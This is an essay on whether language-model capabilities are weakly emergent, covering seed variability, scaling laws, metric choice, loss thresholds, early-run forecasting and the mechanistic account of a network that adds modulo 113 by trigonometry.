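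Kwok and colleagues later made the finding more precise. They removed all other sources of chance and showed that changing one weight at the start reliably sends training to a different solution. To test this, they mixed the weights of the two finished networks in varying proportions. The mixtures had higher error than either network, and renumbering the neurons to make the networks match did not help. A change of the same size had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training.

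Summers and Dinneen had found that variability stayed high even when they kept everything fixed for the first 50 of 500 passes. But they let chance factors vary for the rest of the run, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights only once, so the results may be compatible. The distance between the two sets of weights did not grow exponentially, so this is not chaos in the textbook sense. *A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that rounding differences grow only if the learning rate (the step size η) is above a certain value, and die away below it.

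So an estimate of the initial weights, however good, is not enough to work out the final ones. It doesn't follow that somebody who has the exact initial weights must run the training. Consider the rule

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

for a number between 0 and 1. It is a standard example of chaos, and a tiny change in x₀ soon makes the later values completely different. Yet there is a formula for the nth value:

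xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀)

Given enough digits of x₀, anyone can calculate the thousandth value without calculating the 999 before it. Sensitivity therefore does not rule out a shortcut, and the experiments on networks establish only sensitivity.

### Different weights, same capability

A model's capabilities can be stable even when its weights are sensitive to the random choices made in training. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three training runs of a 3-billion-parameter language model started from different random weights and used different data orders, but the models' average scores on a set of standard tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein compared fifty runs of the Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes, and found the course of training highly consistent apart from a few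 outliers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also describes a striking similarity in large-scale internal structure among four seeds, although one feature developed differently in two of them.

Model size seems to affect whether the predictions of differently seeded language models converge again late in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart such models' next-token predictions were. The predictions first converged, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again in all but the smaller models.

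For some capabilities, the random seed decides whether a model acquires them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, written in a format that makes the task easier. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. Both groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error.

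Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times and trained each version further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at chance or better. In a model three times as large, every version scored around chance or better.

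*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports a similar pattern. In one test, a model sees a sequence of numbers that begins to repeat and must predict the next number. All ten seeds of the two largest models learned to do this, but some seeds of the smaller models never did.

Deriving a capability therefore requires the exact seed in some cases but not in others. Where some seeds succeed and others fail, the share that succeed may be more stable than the result of a single run. Bedau discusses a law of this type for the Game of Life. Most random starting patterns quickly produce a glider, and anyone can estimate the exact proportion by running many of them. Bedau calls such a law weakly emergent if it cannot be derived without simulating many starting conditions. Zhao and colleagues' success rates look like a good candidate, since they come from hundreds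 of training runs and no theory yet predicts them.

### How exact a prediction has to be

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no computation reaches its result faster than the process itself. In later work, Bedau uses this idea to explain why simulation is unavoidable. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that irreducibility rules out only predictions that meet a higher standard than anyone needs.

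The objection considers several readings of Wolfram's idea of irreducibility. If irreducibility rests on the theorem that no single procedure can predict every computation, many procedures might still predict most of the cases that interest us. If it means that no other method scales better as the run gets longer, the guarantee holds only for runs of unlimited length, and another method may be faster over a finite run. Both readings concern exact results, and an approximate description may still be easy to predict. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this for cellular automata that Wolfram classed as irreducible. They coarse-grained the automata by merging neighbouring cells into larger ones, and some of the coarser patterns followed a much simpler, predictable rule.

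Tabatabaei Ghomi uses this to pose a dilemma for Bedau. If prediction must be perfectly accurate and complete, irreducibility guarantees unpredictability, but no real system is predictable by that standard, so everything in nature becomes emergent. If good approximations count, irreducibility no longer guarantees unpredictability, and how emergent something is depends on how much error someone will accept.

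Requiring perfect prediction would not help to describe capabilities, even though it is a realistic standard for training. Under that standard, the last decimal of an arbitrary weight would be weakly emergent if it counted as a macrostate, and so would the list of pictures that Summers and Dinneen's network misclassified. The standard is realistic because, unlike in weather forecasting, an exact match is possible: a second run with the same seed on deterministic hardware gives exactly the same weights.

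A capability is much coarser than a list of weights. Someone who had seen one of Summers and Dinneen's networks finish training could have correctly predicted that the next would get about 90% right, without knowing which thousand or so answers would differ between the two. This supports Tabatabaei Ghomi's point that approximate prediction can be possible even when exact prediction is not.

The dilemma is less of a problem for the 1997 definition, however, because that definition concerns predicting one macrostate at a time, not the complete microstate. Whether the R pentomino stops growing is already a coarse question with a yes-or-no answer, and still nobody has found a shortcut to it. Coarse-graining makes some questions easy but leaves others as hard as before. A defender of Bedau therefore can't conclude that a capability is unpredictable just because the weights are, and has to make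 the case for each capability separately.

### Degrees of simulation

Emergence may also come in degrees if prediction does. The philosopher Paul Hovda proposed measuring a property's emergence by how much simulation is needed to derive it. Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks the proposal fails as an account of what a system is like in itself, because Hovda concedes that the amount may depend on the formal language of the derivation and on how one counts its steps.

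This difficulty arises easily with neural networks, where the choice between counting training steps and counting arithmetic operations can change which model's capability is more emergent. In the Pythia experiments, larger models acquired capabilities after fewer training steps on average, but each step takes more computation in a larger model. Suppose a small model learns a task at step 60,000, and a model with six times as many weights learns it at step 20,000, with the same amount of text per step. The capability is then three times as emergent in the small model if we count steps, but twice as emergent in the large one if we count arithmetic operations.

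Researchers could agree to count operations, and comparisons between training runs would then make sense, though Tabatabaei Ghomi does not grant this. It is harder to establish how many operations a derivation needs. The number used in a training run is only an upper limit on the fewest that would suffice, and a better training method or a piece of theory might lower that limit at any time.

Even with an ordinary run, the amount of training needed to derive a capability depends on what one assumes. A Pythia model trains for 143,000 steps. If it acquires a capability at step 20,000, about 14% of the run is enough to show that the model has it at that point. The same 14% is enough to show that the finished model will have it too, if one assumes that the model won't lose it again. The researchers made this assumption for their tasks and checked that it held.

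### Patterns and noise

Berenstain worries that Bedau's definition counts some noise as emergent. If one disorderly arrangement of a Game of Life grid leads to another that can be derived only by simulation, the later one is weakly emergent, even though there is nothing about it to explain. Berenstain therefore also requires the macrostate to be algorithmically compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a complete list of its details.

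Addition passes this test easily. Storing the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 takes 80,000 bits at eight bits per answer, while a program that prints them takes a few hundred. A list of memorised telephone numbers would fail or nearly fail, because their digits follow no rule. This agrees with the common view that rote recall is not emergent.

But the condition admits more cases than Berenstain wants. To keep compressibility independent of anyone's interests, Berenstain uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. That measure doesn't count how long the program takes to run. "Start with the R pentomino and apply the rule 500 times" is therefore a short description of the pattern at step 500, however disorderly it looks. In a deterministic system with a simple starting state, a simulation is a compressed description of everything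 it produces.

The same thing happens in training. The new condition should exclude the addition table's 7,000 untrained answers as noise, since they stay at their initial random values. But computers normally produce "random" values from a seed by a short procedure, so all 7,000 answers can be compressed into a short program that contains the seed and prints them.

Berenstain borrows another requirement, which works better here, from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross. A real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases nobody has observed yet. Someone who has seen half of an adder's answers can predict the rest, but seeing half of the table's untrained answers doesn't let anyone without the seed predict any of the others. Projectibility is also close to what researchers want from a capability, since a model that can add should get new sums right.

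### A forecast at one per cent of the cost

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training a language model at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D (here not the microdynamic) is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to change the weights costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. A model with 7 × 10¹⁰ weights and 1.4 × 10¹² tokens therefore needs

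6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Suppose the developers first train some much smaller models on less text, using 5.9 × 10²¹ operations in total. That is 1% of the operations needed to train the large model, and about as many as it would take to train one model with a tenth of the weights on a tenth of the text. They plot the small models' scores on an arithmetic test, extend the curve, and forecast that the large model will be able to add. They then train the large model and find that it can. Leaving aside how often such forecasts succeed, did the developers derive the capability without simulation?

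The forecasters did not simulate the large model, and none of its weights appeared in the smaller runs, even approximately. If their forecast counts as a derivation, then the model's ability to add can be derived without simulating the model, so the ability is not weakly emergent. However, the forecasters did simulate smaller networks that obey the same kind of update rule.

The forecast also depends on the premise that the curve for the small models continues to the large one, which is not part of the microdynamic or the external conditions. Nobody derived this premise. The developers believe it because similar curves have continued before, much as Bedau's observers come to believe a law about gliders after watching many random grids. Bedau's definition allows only the microdynamic and the external conditions as premises, so the forecast is good evidence for the capability but not a derivation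 of it. A capability can therefore be weakly emergent even if the developers know in advance that it will appear.

Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found something similar in the Game of Life itself. Simple equations predicted the large-scale behaviour well once Schmickl had fitted them to simulation data, but a model built up from the rule for single squares predicted it badly. This doesn't establish the strong emergence in the title, because the failure of one such model doesn't show that every derivation from the rule must fail. Still, Schmickl obtained the successful equations the way the developers obtained their curve, by fitting them to the results of earlier runs.

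By Hovda's measure, whether a capability can be derived only by running the training depends on the premises allowed. If the derivation may assume that the curve continues, it needs at most 5.9 × 10²¹ operations. Without that assumption, every known derivation needs at least a hundred times as many.

If somebody proved from the update rule and the statistics of the text that the curve has to continue, the developers' forecast would become a derivation by way of smaller systems. Bedau's definition concerns all derivations that exist, whether or not anyone has found them, so the proof would show that the large model's ability to add was never weakly emergent.

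## How far capabilities can be forecast before training

In the hypothetical case, the developers correctly forecast that their large model would be able to add. Real forecasts have a mixed record. Researchers can use smaller models to forecast a large model's loss fairly well, and sometimes its average score over many tasks, but they are much worse at forecasting a single capability.

### Scaling laws

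A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and then use to estimate the loss of larger ones. The most common form, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) give it in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is in essence

L(N, D) = ε + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five numbers come from the fit. The constant ε is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, so it estimates the entropy of the data.

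Suppose that models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion weights, all trained on the same very large text, have losses of 3.3, 2.5 and 2.1. The first tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. If the reductions keep halving, a model with 10 billion weights will have a loss of 1.9, and no model of this family will get below 1.7. Wei and colleagues note that real curves of this kind have continued over more than seven orders of magnitude.

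Such laws are hard to fit. The two most influential studies, from 2020 and 2022, reached contradictory conclusions about how to divide a budget between more weights and more text, and according to later surveys, laws based on small models are unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They estimated a law from models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Researchers who had found no law in small models may have tried too few combinations.

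Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss is little help in predicting a particular capability, because the loss is an average over the whole text. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in a million. A model whose loss on those tokens falls from 3.9 to zero has learned to add, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.000004.

### The jumps of 2022 and the choice of metric

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones did much better. On an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion weights and 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations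 or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did substantially better.

On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, failure at every available size turned out to be poor evidence about larger models. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one solved example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had neither of the changes they proposed, later scored above chance with 540 billion weights.

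In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation for many of the jumps. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and that the test gives credit only if all ten are right, a metric called exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

exact-match rate = p¹⁰

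| Probability of getting each token right | Exact-match rate | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If an answer has ten tokens and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes an average of three wrong tokens per answer but raises the exact-match rate by only 11 percentage points. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes half as many wrong tokens and raises the rate by 49 points. Steady gains in per-token accuracy therefore look like a sudden jump in the exact-match rate after a long period near zero. A small test makes the jump look sharper, because a model at 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand right and will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

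Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but treating them as independent worked fairly well as an approximation. They gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches in the same answers. On larger tests, even the small models scored above chance on exact match.

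Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that an earlier list had marked as emergent on BIG-Bench were scored by exact match or an all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. That share would prove little on its own, since the tasks scored in these ways might differ from the others in difficulty. LaMDA provides stronger evidence, because its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they rescored its answers with a continuous metric. They also deliberately produced a jump in networks that reconstruct images, by counting an image as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff.

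Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match can hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they objected that this did not let anyone predict the model size at which the score would rise. The formula partly resolves this objection for exact match, because anyone who can forecast p can calculate the rate. Whether p can be forecast has to be tested for each task.

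The smoother curve therefore removes an obstacle to prediction, but the deduction base has to include the small models' token probabilities, because their exact-match scores may all be zero. The smoother curve does not make the capability less novel. If having the capability means getting at least 90% of the answers right, only the last model in the table has it, so the capability is new relative to the other three models. Exact match is not an arbitrary choice for arithmetic, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed claims of sharpness and unpredictability, but they explicitly leave open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities.

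### Thresholds in the loss

Some jumps in performance remain when the metric is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve tasks. When they plotted scores against loss instead of size, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight tasks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, two sets of school and professional examinations and two sets of mathematical word problems, models scored no better than chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2.

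For the examinations, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the right option showed the same threshold. The other metric was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used for LaMDA. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task.

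An example with four options supports their argument. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that gives 0.7 to a randomly chosen option and 0.1 to each of the others has an average score of 1.02. Training could move a model from the second set of probabilities to the first, improving its score smoothly without teaching it anything about the answers. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75. Smooth improvement on a continuous metric can therefore be as misleading as a jump on a discontinuous one.

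Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This is again a novelty criterion, but it now compares models by loss. They add that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating the scores of models with higher loss. That seems right when those scores are all at chance, but other facts about the same models may help with prediction. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell et al. (2024), in which fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear at a smaller scale, so a small model's response to fine-tuning could help predict an ability that its score doesn't yet show.

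Once researchers know the threshold, they can combine it with a scaling law. In the invented family with losses of 2.5 at 100 million weights and 2.1 at 1 billion, the fitted curve reaches the threshold of 2.2 at about 480 million weights, so examination scores should start to rise there. But someone first had to train a model past the threshold to find it. The forecast also works only for models trained on the same text, divided into tokens the same way, because losses on different texts are not comparable.

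*Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a stronger version of this finding, that models with equal loss have the same capabilities if their pre-training data are the same. Even if this is true, researchers cannot use it to predict which capabilities will appear at a new level of loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also reports evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in task performance.

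### Averages and single tasks

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) proposed a law that relates a model's loss to its average performance over many tasks, but left the prediction of individual tasks to future work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in that study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, as the loss improved, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

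An average can be predictable even if none of its components is. Suppose a model either passes or fails each of 100 tasks, with no partial credit, and ten more tasks switch from fail to pass each time the model doubles in size. The average score rises by ten points per doubling, which is easy to extrapolate, but the trend doesn't show which ten tasks will switch next. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* favours a similar explanation for why the loss itself is smooth, in which the curve is the sum of many small, abrupt gains.

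Other results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* suggest that some of the irregularity comes from how researchers measure. On one question-answering test, models trained on the web corpus RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, C4, when their error, or loss, was measured on C4, but slower when it was measured on computer code. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in a study whose models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range.

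The 39% figure therefore applies to existing methods, and Lourie, Hu and Cho describe the laws as unreliable "under current practice". A failed forecast cannot show that a capability is non-deducible in principle, because researchers may not yet have found the relevant scaling law. They found some scaling laws only after trying dozens of settings.

Some forecasts of task performance have succeeded. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) models performance as a function of training computation and the amount of relevant text in the prompt. It reports accurate predictions for two Llama-2 models, and the fitted relationship also held for models not used to fit it, over three orders of magnitude in computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the high scores that models with a given amount of pre-training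 can reach after post-training, rather than each model's score. This is sensible because post-training can greatly change performance without any change in pre-training.

A trend over time in the best available models would have the same weakness. Suppose many benchmarks are combined into one index, and the best score rises by a steady 12 points a year for two years. Then, a month after the last record, a new model beats it by six points, a gain that would have taken half a year at the old rate. The earlier trend was a useful guide, but it did not guarantee that progress would continue at the same rate. The break would not refute any scaling law, because the index tracks scores by date and mixes companies whose budgets and methods change. Neither the trend nor the break would show which tasks the new model can do.

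### What the random seed decides

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from chance variation between training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the June 2026 study of Pythia models, used ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. It counts a capability as emerged if, at the end of training, the model's most probable next token for a chosen prompt is correct. The point of emergence is the earliest saved checkpoint at which the most probable token is correct.

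Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeating sequence of numbers. The successful runs differed widely in when they learned the task, with larger models learning it earlier on average. Three other tasks gave similar results, including one that involved working out from a sentence about two people which of them received something.

Getting one token right for one prompt is much less than a capability, if that means reliable performance, and the study found that a model can learn different examples of the same task at different times. But the all-or-nothing definition doesn't cause the jumps, because the probability of the right token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose steeply between neighbouring checkpoints. In the later part of training, these checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, less than 1% of the run.

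The proposed mechanism involves attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head gives weights to the earlier positions and passes on information mainly from those with high weights. To continue a repeated sequence, one head can attend to the previous token while another finds the matching place earlier in the text and copies what came next. The researchers took the last checkpoint before a model succeeded and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement, so it seems the rest of the network could already do its part before these heads attended to the right positions.

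To see why those places are hard to find, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task. The input was a row of random bits, and each output bit depended on whether an odd number of certain input bits were 1. If three bits matter, there are 560 possible sets in a row of 16 and 4,960 in a row of 32. The models learned the 16-bit version, but they almost always failed to learn the 32-bit version within 10,000 steps, except on the simplest patterns. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right bits, the models learned the 16-bit version almost at once.

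Adding heads also helped, and the study suggests that each head has a separate chance of learning the pattern. If that chance were 5% in some stretch of training, at least one of eight heads would learn the pattern 34% of the time, and at least one of sixteen would 56% of the time. Success would then come abruptly in any one run, even though its probability rises steadily. This is still a hypothesis, and the language models were small and the tasks elementary.

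Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the addition experiments with hundreds of seeds. As they made the models larger, the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. However, models with fewer than three layers never managed the longer sums, and a few successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, well before success became typical. Training many models at each size can therefore reveal that a capability is within reach when a single run would usually miss it.

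In another experiment, they trained 80 small models on English sentences and questions. The examples of turning a statement into a question fit both a rule based on grammatical structure and one based on word order. With most random seeds, six-layer models learned the grammatical rule, but with some they learned the word-order rule and got every test question wrong. The models' training losses still formed a single smooth cluster. Near such a split, even an exact forecast of the loss may therefore not be enough to predict which capability a particular model will have.

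In these experiments, two Pythia models can share their architecture, size, training text and objective, yet only one learns to continue the sequence. Such a pair establishes more than a failed forecast does, because it proves that a deduction base without the seed does not determine the result. Similarly, the separate voltages of two batteries do not determine their combined voltage, which also depends on how they are wired. However much forecasting improves, the most anyone could deduce from that base is the probability of success.

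### Forecasts from the early part of a run

Researchers can get around the seed problem by forecasting after training has begun. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds and studied induction, the ability to predict "B" after "A" when "A B" appeared earlier. A head that looks at the previous token has to form first. The time at which this head formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training. An earlier method had predicted the same time for every seed.

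To measure false alarms, Howe also built 33 models in which something blocked the capability, such as missing training data. This control matters because a method that always predicted the capability would never miss one. But the method applies only to capabilities whose precursors researchers already understand. Researchers had to work out the components of induction in trained models before they could look for the first component in new ones.

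Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasting on 682 real training runs. A forecaster saw the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the rest of the curve. Skill was scored from 0 for repeating the last value to 1 for a perfect forecast. The best language models reached 0.66 on smooth loss curves but only 0.43 on the noisier rewards of reinforcement learning. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail.

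One of their smaller experiments comes closer to deduction from the training set-up. They trained a group of models with code changes that took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the outcome could not be predicted from the early curves. Given a description of the changes, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each ranked all 36 pairs of runs correctly. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. Ranking two runs is much easier than foreseeing a new capability, but the forecasters had to reason about what the changes would do.

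In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that the first test of whether a science of AI exists is whether researchers can forecast a model's properties from its training set-up before the run ends, and ideally before it begins. The later, harder tests are redirecting a run that is going wrong and designing training that reliably produces chosen properties. They consider predicting the loss routine, note some recent success in predicting benchmark results, and argue that the challenge is to extend prediction to capabilities and safety.

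They do not think that prediction is sufficient for understanding, since somebody could fit a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it. In one of their examples, Charles Darwin predicted from understanding instead. In 1862 he saw an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that a moth with a tongue of that length must exist. Naturalists found it more than four decades later. Darwin reasoned from what the orchid needed to reproduce, not from a trend in tongue lengths. Researchers reasoned similarly from the problem that language models are trained to solve when they predicted that the models would decode improbable messages less accurately. Most forecasts of when a capability will appear still depend on a curve, or on a precursor that researchers discovered by examining models that already had the capability.

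## New internal structure and what explaining it does to emergence

Most forecasts of capabilities rely on losses and test scores, which measure what a network does but not how it does it. The complexity scientists Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that such evidence can never establish emergence. They call a capability emergent only if the network has also formed a new coarse-grained representation that accounts for it.

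Coarse-graining replaces many detailed variables with a few that still predict the behaviour of interest. For example, a physicist could describe a fluid by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts its flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. These quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that molecular details add nothing useful to the prediction. The change that makes such a description possible can be gradual.

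Performance alone cannot show whether a system has coarse-grained anything. A complete table of sums gives the same answers as an adder, but it stores each answer separately, while the adder works them all out from a few variables, such as digits and carries. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell therefore require a stricter kind of novelty, in which both the system's performance and its internal organisation are new.

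### Five conditions and the argument from programming

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more components of a generic kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly as some control variable changes, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation permits a new description.
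- **Compression:** the system itself uses compressed representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
- **Novel bases:** the system discovers a new "alphabet" of elements in which it can encode regularities.
- **Generalisation:** abilities that arise from one task help the system with different tasks.

A jump in a model's test scores resembles criticality in physics, but some researchers see important differences. The control variable in physics is usually a single quantity, such as temperature, whereas a language model's "scale" refers to billions of interdependent weights, a huge body of text, or both. A jump in accuracy also doesn't show that anything inside the network has reorganised. For example, a computer program may fail every test until someone adds its last control loop, but nobody would call its sudden success emergent.

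They worry mainly about where the capability comes from. In "knowledge-out" systems, simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex behaviour. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage under pressure, although its atoms were neither designed nor selected to do so. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as organisms, brains, economies and language models, extract their structure from a complex environment. Emergence is harder to establish in these systems because learning can adjust every component individually. If extensive training has "programmed" a property into a network, they write, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent". The more information about the world the training text already contains, the weaker the case for emergence. In the extreme case, a network would have an internal variable for every variable in its environment and would coarse-grain nothing.

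The best reply is that evolution and learning also put information into organisms, and biologists still call many of the results emergent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell accept this and list several evolved or learned examples: insects leave chemical traces that guide a colony to food, birds in a flock avoid obstacles together, and networks of threshold units form memories that correct errors. So a capability that comes from selection or training can still be emergent.

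They could answer that every bird in a flock follows the same few rules, whereas gradient descent tunes each weight separately to improve the network's output. But the connections in a memory network also have individual values, which depend on the patterns it stores. The argument from programming therefore adds little to their main requirement. A trained function can be emergent if it works through a few coarse-grained variables, but not if it is only a long list of memorised answers. Finding out which it is requires evidence from inside the network.

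### A network that adds on a circle

The most thoroughly studied example began with the discovery of delayed generalisation, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named grokking. In *Grokking*, they reported that small networks sometimes memorise their training examples but still perform at chance on new ones, and begin to get the new ones right only much later in training. They also found that smaller training sets required more training before this happened.

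Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. Its task was addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 30 gives 17. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

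The network had learned to add by trigonometry. In outline, Nanda and colleagues describe its method as follows:

1. Turn a and b into angles wa and wb, and represent each angle by its cosine and sine. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Calculate the cosine and sine of w(a + b).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the score is 1 at every frequency. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer to 100 + 30, which is 17, scores 5. The wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as high as the right answer's 1, but only 1.40 over all five frequencies.

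Several experiments support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made the loss significantly worse, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with simple trigonometric formulas increased the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

They then used two measures to look for signs of the method earlier in training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five key frequencies. The excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

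| Passes through the training pairs | Restricted and excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Restricted stays high; excluded falls as the network memorises | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Restricted begins to fall; excluded rises | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Restricted keeps falling; excluded levels off | Drops suddenly |

The trigonometric method thus developed gradually while the usual test showed no improvement. Until late in training, memorised answers interfered with it on unseen pairs. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers because the trigonometric method solved the task with smaller weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint, and with enough training data they generalised without a delay.

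This network meets at least two of the five conditions. It replaced thousands of memorised answers with a compressed method, and it adopted a new basis for representing numbers, made of sines and cosines. It also handled unseen pairs, though that is a modest kind of generalisation because the task stayed the same. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the algorithm as representing numbers by rotations and combining those rotations. Anyone who knows the algorithm can predict the network's answers without looking at its weights.

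The example also shows that the argument from programming depends on which property is called emergent. The researchers chose addition modulo 113 as the task and trained the network to get it right, so they designed for the capability, but nobody chose the circle that the network uses to do the addition.

### Later corrections

Later research confirmed the circle but revised the account of how the network combines two numbers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found a circular arrangement and calls it a robust regularity. Zhong and colleagues claimed in 2023 that networks learn one of two methods, depending on their architecture. In the "Clock" method, which matches the second step above, the network adds the two angles. In the "Pizza" method, it adds the two points on the circle as if they were arrows. The resulting arrow points midway between the two arrows and is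 shorter the further apart they are.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published. They found that the supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped pattern as the Pizza network. In each network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the group of first-layer neurons they analysed. They concluded that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

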